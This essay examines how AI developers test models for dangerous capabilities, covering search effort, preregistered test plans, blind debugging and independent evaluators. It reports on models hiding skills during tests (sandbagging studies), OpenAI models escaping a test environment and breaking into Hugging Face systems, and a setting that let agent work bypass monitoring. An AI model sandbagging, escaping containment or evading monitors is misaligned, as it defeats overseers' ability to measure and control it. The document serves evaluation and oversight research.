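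The same post suggests letting a model spend tokens until its performance levels off or it has cost more than paying a person to do the same work. The human cost is a useful minimum budget because it doesn't depend on spotting a plateau. A person who needs 20 hours for The Last Ones would cost $2,000 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour. That would pay for about 200 runs at AISI's average cost on its shorter puzzles.

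### Matching the attacker

An evaluator can't try every method, so the minimum amount of searching has to be based on something other than the model. The most useful standard is what a real attacker could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the test team as a proxy for the people who might misuse the model and examines whether the team has more labor and skill than they do. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model, and its members are probably more skilled.

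The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes its requirement that companies use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". The examples include adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

To apply the standard, the evaluator first describes the attacker: the number of people, their skills, time, computing budget and data, how many failed attempts they can make, and whether they can retrain the model or only send it messages. The minimum testing effort should be at least as large on every count. Three skilled people working for three months put in about 1,500 hours, and four staff testing for a week cover about a tenth of that. The staff may work faster because they know the model and can use a version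 that doesn't refuse requests, but the developer should have to argue that they are ten times faster.

An evaluator who only matches one attacker's effort searches too little if there are many attackers. Suppose 20 groups each try five methods, and each method has an independent 10% chance of revealing the capability. Any one group fails 59% of the time, but if all 100 methods are different, the chance that every group fails is less than one in 30,000. In practice the groups would repeat many of each other's ideas, so their combined search would be narrower than 100 methods, but still much wider than one group's.

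An evaluator who gains from a negative result can reduce the minimum search effort to very little by assuming a weak attacker, such as an amateur with a laptop. The developer should therefore justify the attacker it assumes and its margin for repeated attempts before testing. Committing to both publicly makes them harder to change later.

Attackers also improve, so Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests when scaffolds and training methods advance. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer releases the model's weights, the test team would have to match everyone who will ever work on it, and Redwood doubts that any team could.

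### OpenAI's search before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. OpenAI can't take back such a model or add safeguards to copies people already have. A finding that gpt-oss could reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity would have been a serious obstacle to releasing it, so OpenAI was running a test in which it stood to gain from a negative result.

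*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its best training methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert data. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles.

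The training raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified gpt-oss beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. The training barely helped in cybersecurity, where the model never completed any of five simulated network attacks when it was given no hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples from another model, choosing the best of several possible next steps, and repeating attempts, and they say none added more than four percentage points.

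This was a demanding search by the standard of matching the attacker, especially in biology. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the study, o3 had passed the expert level on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's verdict therefore depended heavily on that test. The reviewers urged OpenAI to train gpt-oss on similar problems. OpenAI made a set by having o3 insert errors into real protocols, but gpt-oss still fell short of the experts.

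The search in cybersecurity was weaker. Wallace and colleagues report that most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. A better scaffold can sometimes fix such problems, but theirs were simple, and they say more elaborate ones had improved performance in other work. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 doesn't remove this weakness, because a better scaffold might have raised both scores.

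They also estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think that many tries could be practical for a well-funded attacker who can practice on a private copy of the software, but would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. So the verdict depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes.

Three outside reviewers commented on the methods: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. METR says OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of the recommendations METR had marked urgent.

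OpenAI declined a recommendation that all its tests use best-of-N scaffolding, which generates several answers and keeps the best. It had partly tried this and stopped because it expected little more from full reruns. Stopping was probably reasonable for the hacking puzzles, where the gain had been small. The biology evidence is less convincing because OpenAI had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which can't reveal a correct answer that only a minority of copies find.

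Time also limited the review. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model has no such deadline. These limits are evidence that the search was shorter than it could have been, but not that OpenAI stopped because the results looked good, since the preliminary results it first gave the reviewers came from a different model, o4-mini.

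### Measuring the searchers

A team can meet a minimum number of hours, dollars or methods and still search badly. Evaluators can instead measure how well a team finds capabilities by planting one. Someone trains a model to hide a skill, and the team tries to bring it out without knowing whether or where a skill is hidden. The person who planted the skill knows what the model can do, so they can tell if the team misses it.

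Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the performance. On multiple-choice questions it took a few hundred. Training on poor examples restored less, however many the researchers used. That is worrying for dangerous capabilities, because good examples of a new kind of cyberattack, for instance, may not exist.

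AISI, the safety research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested a team of searchers under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which hid a skill during tests, and the searchers had to identify which ones. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one that was hiding a skill and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

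The method of searching mattered more than the hours spent on it. Prompting was unreliable, but training a model on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding a skill. Training on different tasks did not do this. An evaluator who required at least 160 hours of prompting could have met that minimum and still reported a false negative.

Training also sometimes improved the models that weren't hiding any ability, so the searchers had trouble telling them apart from the models that were. This difficulty matters less in a capability test. If attackers can retrain the model, the evaluator needs to know how well it performs after training, whether or not it was hiding the skill before. If attackers can only send messages, an evaluator who trains the model may credit it with a skill that no user could elicit.

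A team's success at drawing out hidden skills in one model may not carry over to another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a technique that alters a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. In eleven models, the technique recovered hidden skills about as well as training did. On programming tasks, it worked with models specialized for code but was fragile with a general reasoning model. A team should therefore practice on the model it is about to judge, or on a closely related one.

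By planting skills, the evaluator can replace the assumed 10% chance per method with a measured miss rate for the whole search, but this takes many trials. A team that finds all ten planted skills could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If the team gives a capability even odds of being present and then finds nothing in a real test, the chance that it is present could still be as high as 21%. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, the team would have to find all 59 of 59 planted skills. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across their practice and final games, and say that this is too few to estimate detection rates.

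Even a good record of finding planted skills probably overstates how well a search would find real ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that skills hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than skills a model hides for its own reasons. A skill that appears only with a complicated scaffold and 50 million tokens differs from both. A conflicted evaluator could also plant skills that are easy to find, so someone else should choose them and include some that only long runs can reveal.

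The team should search for the planted skills with the same methods, token budgets and hours that it will use in the real test. If it misses too many, the minimum search effort is too low. The evaluator should raise it and try again with newly planted skills, because the team will have learned where the old ones were.

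## Writing and registering the test plan in advance

A minimum search effort is no safeguard if the evaluator can lower it once the results look good. The evaluator therefore has to preregister it, which means writing it down before the first attempt, along with every other choice that could tilt the result, and depositing the document somewhere that records the date. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a demanding ideal for such plans, under which each step allows only one interpretation and the researchers may take no other steps. Capability testers will always run into problems they didn't foresee, so they can't fully meet that ideal, but they can settle the most important choices in advance.

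### What the plan has to settle

The claim "the model is not dangerous in cybersecurity" is too vague to test unless it specifies what counts as a success, how often the model would have to succeed, and which attacker the evaluator has in mind. It also needs to name the exact version of the model, because a developer may test an early version and sell a later one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed the version of each of three models and used a program that stopped the test if a different version answered.

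The evaluator then sets the minimum search effort and justifies it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, including the assumption that they elicited the model's abilities adequately. They say that if a developer can't defend its assumptions, nobody should conclude anything about the model beyond the specific tests.

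The stopping rule has to cover a test that ends without a clear answer. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) allowed three verdicts: a pass, a clean negative, and a third for any test in which something prevented a clear answer. The third verdict required the researchers to name the obstacle and what would remove it. Capability tests need this option too, because otherwise an evaluator who runs out of time will be tempted to call an unclear result negative.

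The plan needs a rule for discarding attempts, since an evaluator can gain both by keeping failures caused by faults and by throwing out successes. In the test where 29 straight failures are enough to reject a 10% success rate, suppose six of those failures happened only because a tool crashed. The model then had only 23 real chances, and a model with a 10% success rate fails 23 times in a row 8.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% for 29. Throwing out successes is worse, because an evaluator who can dismiss one success as a glitch and run another attempt in its place will pass the same model 18% of the time. The plan should list the faults that justify discarding an attempt, such as a crashed tool or a lost connection. Someone who doesn't know whether the attempt succeeded should apply the list, and the team should rerun whatever that person discards.

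The evaluator also has to report every attempt, starting from the first day that anyone on the team could use the model. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that cheap repetition and weak reporting norms make it easy for researchers to exploit flexible choices and hard for others to notice. An attempt can cost very little. The preliminary stage of the test in *Information Limits* cost $8.76.

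Academic researchers usually deposit their plans in a public registry or code repository. The physics researchers also gave each plan a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone edits the plan. Hashes suit tests of dangerous capabilities because a developer can publish the hash immediately and show the plan, which may describe attack methods, only to reviewers. But a developer could also publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal the most convenient one. The registry should therefore accept one plan per test and number any later versions.

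A test plan has to be registered before the researchers see the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, states that its protocol was registered before the manuscript was posted. That alone doesn't prove that it was registered before the researchers saw the data.

Someone also has to read the registered plan and check it against the paper. Jessica, writing on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a paper on the benefits of rigorous research practices, including preregistration, whose authors said they had preregistered all their confirmatory analyses. Two critics reported that the main analysis was missing from the plan. Jessica searched the deposited files and found two plans, neither of which appeared to describe it.

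### A plan for one cyber test

The plan below is for a developer testing whether its model can take over a simulated company network. The numbers are only examples, and the developer would have to justify them.

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that it intends to release |
| Claim to refute | With at least one of the methods below, the model takes control of the network's main server, without human help or cheating, in at least 10% of attempts |
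| Attacker | Two skilled people with a month to prepare, access to a service for retraining the model, and one real try at the target |
| Minimum search effort | 320 staff hours, 100 million tokens per attempt, and four kinds of method: planning prompts, hacking tools, several copies working together, and further training on similar tasks |
| Stopping rule | Keep a separate e-value for each method, always betting on a 2% success rate, and report a negative result only when all four have reached 20 |
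| Discarded attempts | Only for faults on the attached list; a colleague who can't see the outcomes decides, and the team reruns the attempt |
| Record | Every attempt since the team first had the model; successes in pilot runs count |
| Early end | Report that the test could not rule out the capability, and apply the safeguards |
| Deposit | A public registry, before the first attempt, with a hash for the sensitive parts |

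An e-value takes at least 36 attempts to reach 20, so the developer needs at least 144 attempts in all. If the true success rate is 2% with every method, the developer will need about 240 on average. At $120 an attempt, twice the most AISI paid for a run with half this token budget, 240 attempts would cost about $29,000.

Using four methods doesn't weaken the error guarantee. If the negative result is wrong, at least one method must have a true success rate of 10% or more, and that method's e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee covers only the four methods on the list.

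### Effort may grow but never shrink

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a general protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, lets teams return to earlier stages as long as they document and justify what they change. This is sensible for most evaluations but too lenient for an evaluator with a conflict of interest, who can nearly always find a respectable reason for doing less. For example, after two methods have failed, the team may skip the expensive retraining on the grounds that it is unlikely to change anything.

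A one-way rule is simpler to check. After seeing results, the evaluator may add methods, tokens, staff time or attempts, but may not remove any that the plan requires. The plan's minimum applies only to negative results, so a developer willing to treat the model as capable can stop at any time. If money runs out or the network fails permanently before the minimum is met, the developer reports that it could not rule out the capability.

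The rule needs one qualification, because an evaluator can also use extra attempts to make an early success look rarer. Extra attempts should turn an unfavorable result into a negative one only under the stopping rule in the plan above. The plan's e-values allow for extra attempts.

Under the plan above, one lucky success wouldn't count as proof of the capability. This matters because a developer could object that if effort can only grow, a harmless model will eventually succeed by luck. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand. After such a success, the developer would need to make more attempts with the same method, and a model this weak would still pass.

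The objection is stronger when the evaluator reports the best of many methods. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 methods ten times each, and the model's true success rate is 2% with each. There is a 98% chance that at least one method will show a success rate of 10% or more. The evaluator should therefore run fresh attempts with the best-scoring method before reporting its rate. The objection is strongest where a model can succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing has a 94% chance of guessing right at least once in ten tries, so it would make no sense to count only the best try. Hardly anyone gains control of a server by guessing, so even a rare success there is evidence of capability, though the developer should report how many attempts it took.

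The rule allows extra effort but does not require it. A developer that has met the minimum and satisfied the stopping rule may report a negative result, even if a critic can think of another method to try.

### What registration changed in heart trials

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, including the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which its board stopped early. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did.

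Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication and none of the 30 earlier ones. A researcher who must name the main outcome in advance can't measure several outcomes and then present the best result as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If those 12 don't include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome, researchers free to choose the main outcome afterward could have reported 14 positive trials out of 25, or 56%, almost exactly the share among the earlier trials.

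The drop is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that registration was the cause, because registration coincided completely with the later period. Kaplan and Irvin found that the two groups compared drugs with placebos about equally often, which removes one rival explanation. However, approvals of new heart drugs had also been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Maziarz adds that the American registry at first required very few details and no main outcome. If so, early registration may have restrained researchers less than it appears to have.

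Preregistration has had mixed results in other fields. Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report all the hypotheses in their plans, and another that researchers often departed from their plans without disclosing it. In economics, sufficiently detailed plans seem to reduce the manipulation of results. A brief registration that nobody compares with the final report probably does little.

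Registration should also help prevent a developer at a release gate from choosing its outcome after seeing the results, even though the developer wants a negative result and the heart researchers wanted positive ones. Suppose a test has five tasks, and the model has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each. A developer that can pick its headline task afterwards has a 97% chance of finding one that the model failed, compared with a 50% chance of a failure if it names the task in advance.

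Registration does much less to prevent weak tests. A weak test helps a developer but not a researcher who hopes for a positive result, so the heart registry didn't need to judge whether a trial was strong enough. When the evaluator gains from a negative result, somebody has to review the strength of the planned test before it starts and compare the report with the plan afterwards.

### AI tests with registered plans

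Researchers have begun to register other AI evaluations besides the trial of novices in the biology laboratory. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents cause, the researchers tuned their methods on four models and set others aside until they had fixed the criteria, tasks and scoring programs. They ran those models last and read the results only once, after every run had finished. They later tested two Claude models under the same rules, but labelled those results exploratory and left them out of the main totals, as the plan required.

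After a review, the researchers closed five gaps in the first test plan for *Information Limits*. One would have let them decide after seeing data when to extend a series to 32 runs. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could have used such a gap as an optional stopping rule. The researchers also amended the plan three times, once because a company's system rejected a setting it specified. They published each amendment before starting the runs it covered, so readers can see what they knew when they made it.

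These examples show that teams can register AI tests without fixing every detail, but none of these tests was used to decide whether to release a model. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes whether the evaluators published a verifiable, dated plan before they built the evaluation, and whether that plan stated how they would choose or exclude tasks. A developer could cover both points in a few lines of its safety report.

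### Debugging without seeing the score

A plan can't list every bug in advance, so the evaluator still has to decide during the test which ones to look for. Physicists have long had the same problem. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who compare their result with accepted theory, search for bugs if the two disagree, and stop searching once they agree. This practice favors the expected result over a discovery, so the bias resembles that of a developer who expects and wants a negative result.

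Physicists' remedy is blind analysis, in which they decide how to process the data before they can see the result. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example by Dunnington, who was measuring a property of the electron. He left one angle in his apparatus unmeasured until he was ready to publish, so he couldn't calculate the result during the analysis. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), particle physicists adopted the method after Luis Alvarez examined a group's claim to have found free quarks. The group had corrected the raw data in several ways and chosen which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

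In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) explains that a computer can hide the true results by adding random noise, shifting them all by a secret amount or scrambling the labels. The researchers can analyze the data further after the computer reveals the results, but they have to label that work "post-blind" and treat it as less credible.

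A capability test could use score-blind debugging, in which the people who repair the test don't know how the repairs will affect the score. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, one to hide the results and one to plan the analysis. Here, a colleague would remove the success marks from the transcripts and mix in transcripts from older models under scrambled names. The engineers would then check a random sample for crashed tools, broken tasks, cheating and faulty grading, and apply each repair to every affected attempt, whichever model made it. They could stop after 59 randomly chosen transcripts in a row without a new fault, which is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the transcripts contain a fault they haven't yet found. The colleague would reveal the scores only after the engineers had finished.

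Hiding the score won't always work, because an engineer who reads to the end of a transcript can often tell whether the model broke in. The colleague can cut off the last steps for the first round of checks and give the full transcript to someone else to check the grading. Scrambled model names still help when the outcome is obvious, because the engineer doesn't know whether the result came from the model awaiting release.

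Some physicists think the drawbacks of blind analysis outweigh its benefits. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that the method can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent researchers from studying unexpected events. The evidence of bias is also disputed. Advocates point to published values that shifted over time, but the large shifts in the paper's examples came with big improvements in measuring equipment. The advocates admitted they couldn't say conclusively whether bias had affected the measurements.

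The case for blinding is stronger in capability tests, because the developer has money at stake and most of the work is looking for faults. But a strange transcript may be the first sign of a skill that nobody planned to test, so the engineers should see nearly everything except the outcome. Someone who isn't blinded should also watch the live runs in case the model attacks systems outside the test.

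Physicists have an unwritten rule against changing anything after they reveal the result, unless it would be plainly stupid not to. The one-way rule suggests a softer version for capability tests. If the team finds a broken tool after seeing the scores, it should repair the tool and rerun the attempts, since that can only give the model a fairer chance. If the team finds that a success came from cheating, it can remove that success, but it should publish the scores with and without it and have someone with no stake in the release confirm the decision.

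### Plans that aim low

A developer can follow a registered plan perfectly and still mislead readers. Maziarz calls the scientific version of this "pre-hacking". Researchers often know from experience how a choice will affect the result, so they can pick a design that favors the result they want and then register it. A drug company, for example, could work out which patients benefit most and register a trial that enrolls only them.

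An AI developer that gains from a negative result can still bias a test it registers in advance. It could try a good scaffold and a poor one in a few private pilot runs, register a test that uses the poor one, and report every attempt from then on.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes one defense. The researchers ran pilots on 14 existing models, registered their method on 25 March 2026, and applied it to six models that companies released later, so they couldn't have tried it privately on those six first. They also said in advance which future models would qualify, and treated only the first as a confirmatory test.

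A developer would have to adapt this, because its staff can use a model months before the public can. It could file the plan before the model finishes training and tune its methods on the previous model. Those methods may work poorly on the new model, so the team should be free to improve them later, which the one-way rule allows.

Honest evaluators need pilot runs too. AISI includes a pilot study in its elicitation protocol and has its researchers report both positive and negative results to one another. Particle physicists who tune an analysis on some of their data leave that data out of the final result, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains. A capability tester should leave out only the pilot failures, because dropping them makes a negative result harder to reach, while dropping a genuine success would hide the capability the test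 is meant to detect.

New methods may also appear after the developer files its plan. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in October 2024 when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was less practical than requiring an overall argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. It also warned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. The same revision replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort Anthropic expected from attackers. The new standard is better in principle, but outsiders can check a percentage much more easily.

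Anthropic's experience with the first policy shows both the drawbacks and the benefits of written commitments. In its review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly to improve elicitation. A one-way rule would not count that delay as a failure. The review also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

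In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic introduces its recommendations for the whole industry by saying it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. That is reasonable for a policy meant to last through several generations of models, but it is a weak reason not to file a plan a few weeks before testing a particular model, when the team already knows its tasks, tools and budget. The policy requires Anthropic to describe its evaluations and their results in its Risk Reports, but not to register the plan first.

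## Giving the decision to stop to someone else

A registered plan still leaves some judgments to the people who carry it out. They have to decide whether an odd success was cheating, whether a crashed attempt should be rerun, and whether the team tried four kinds of method or just reworded one. A developer that gains from a negative result can easily settle the doubtful cases in its own favor, so it is safer to let someone else decide when the test is finished.

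Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee independence. If the developer picks the evaluator, pays them, controls their access to the model and can overrule their conclusion, they have little more freedom than an employee.

### Monitoring committees in drug trials

Medicine has long experience of taking the decision to stop a trial away from people who want a particular answer. The sponsor of a large drug trial usually appoints a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial and no stake in the drug. At planned intervals, a separate statistician shows the committee how the treated and untreated patients are doing. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see these figures, so they can't act on an encouraging trend. The committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor formally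 makes the decision but seldom goes against the advice. The board that ended the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial early was a committee of this kind.

A panel for capability tests could work in a similar way. The developer could end the test at any time by treating the model as capable and adding the safeguards. But it could not report a negative result until the panel agreed that the team had made the minimum search effort and satisfied the stopping rule. The panel would also rule on disputed attempts. The engineers have to see results because they need to read transcripts to do their work, but the managers who set the launch date don't need to see any results until the panel has closed the test.

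Committees that monitor drug trials worry about running a trial too long, because patients may be getting the worse treatment. A longer AI test mostly takes more money and time, so a panel can require more work before letting the test stop. It could also require too much, since there is always another method to try. The plan can prevent this by capping the extra work, for example at half the registered minimum, so that a panel could add up to 160 staff hours to a minimum of 320.

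A weakness of the medical approach is that the sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee. Keeping the interim results from the sponsor limits the harm. But an AI developer already knows its model well when the test begins, and could choose panel members who are easily satisfied.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on who should pick and pay an inspector comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year and normally hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

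The old system already had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements. An AI evaluator who skimps on elicitation saves money in much the same way.

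A lottery put 233 plants into the new arrangement and left 240 in the old one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

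Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often only just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more truthfully under the new terms, which makes it unlikely that the new arrangement simply attracted more honest auditors. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

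Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checking. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay does little if a plant can still bribe the auditor and nobody re-checks the readings, and re-checks do little if the auditor still needs the plant's business next year. They also warn that other industries may respond differently.

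Re-checking is harder for AI tests. A second reading at a factory's outlet shows fairly well whether the first was honest, but if a second team also finds no dangerous capability in a model, both teams may have missed it. Suppose an evaluator saves $100,000 by searching too half-heartedly to find any capability, and a central body repeats one test in five. If 40% of models have the capability and the second team finds it half the time when it is present, the re-check exposes the evaluator in only 4% of cases (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50). The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to make skimping unprofitable.

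The central body would do better to compare the hours, methods and tokens in the evaluator's logs with those in the registered plan. It could then catch a half-hearted search whether or not the model had the capability. If it checked one test in five, a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough to deter one.

Rewarding evaluators for accuracy is hard because nobody knows for certain whether a real model has the capability being tested. The central body could include models with planted skills among those it sends for testing, and base part of the evaluators' pay on how many of those skills they find. This would reward thorough searching without favoring a positive or negative result for the model awaiting release.

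### Four arrangements compared

AI developers could bring in outsiders in at least four ways, which divide the powers differently:

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can overrule the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a finished report | The developer, perhaps with an oversight body's approval | Usually the developer | The developer, mainly to documents | The developer |
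| Outside testing before release | The developer, or a government institute by agreement | The developer or taxpayers | The developer, to the model | The developer |
| Assessors inside the company | The developer and the assessors, by agreement | Open to negotiation | The developer, on terms agreed beforehand | The developer, though assessors may be able to appeal to its board |
| Rewards for finding a missed capability | Nobody, since anyone who qualifies may try | Whoever offers the reward | The developer, or anyone holding a downloadable model | Whoever judges the claims |

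Developers keep most of the power in the arrangements they use today. Any of the four arrangements could include a panel with the authority to refuse a negative result, but none includes one by default.

Review of a finished report can be a limited check, as Anthropic's policy shows. Under version 3.4, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about release. Unless the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, only after they have decided.

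Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. It must also do so if the Trust asks, a power Anthropic gave the Trust in April 2026. A model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If testing stops too early and Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model hasn't crossed it, no outside review is required unless the Trust asks for one. Tests for biological weapons can also go without outside review, because a model can cross that threshold without counting as "highly capable".

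The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. The Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticize the company freely as long as they protect confidential information.

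However, the review starts after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, and the policy doesn't entitle reviewers to run their own tests, so they can object that the testers stopped too soon but can't reopen the test. Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, but because the policy has no stopping rule, Anthropic could pass after a very short search. The company seems to see the limits of judging its own work, since it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

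Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular, who test models before release, can try methods that the developer's staff didn't think of. They also decide when to stop their own tests, as long as they finish in time. Using several teams makes it less likely that a capability is missed. If each of five teams has an independent 50% chance of missing a capability, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because teams that use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

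The British government funds AISI, so an AI company can't threaten its income. The company can still decide how early AISI sees the model, and for how long. Outside testers also have no say over when the developer ends its own search. The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, for example, could not make OpenAI adopt the recommendations it declined.

**Assessors inside the company.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. The paper is mainly about the risks of companies using AI internally, such as agents that evade monitoring, but it lists testing new models for dangerous capabilities as a possible extension.

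Evaluators have tried the idea twice. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The employee found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In one, changing a single setting could let an agent's work bypass the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another within a day.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to more visits after early drafts of their report raised questions. They still couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also had the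 right to remove almost any nonpublic information from the report.

Charnock and colleagues discuss two ways to end such an assessment. A fixed date makes costs predictable, but the assessors may run out of time, and they have a reason not to follow up a surprising finding if doing so would delay the planned work. The assessment could instead continue until it meets written criteria, such as completing certain tests or answering every question with an agreed level of confidence. This gives assessors time to fix faults and rerun tests. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a maximum length, in case the work continues after it stops being useful.

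Some people would rather have assessors stay permanently, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Companies then couldn't invite assessors only when they expected a good result. Permanent assessors could also keep testing after a release and reopen a negative result when someone found a better method. The release would still need a verdict by a certain day, so even permanent assessors would need a stopping rule.

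Under the proposal, assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of what they wrote. Developers could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. A senior employee responsible for safety would answer the report, and serious disputes would go to the board. Charnock and colleagues would like the most serious unresolved concerns to eventually go to a government body. Without that step, the developer could still overrule the assessors, but its board and the public would know.

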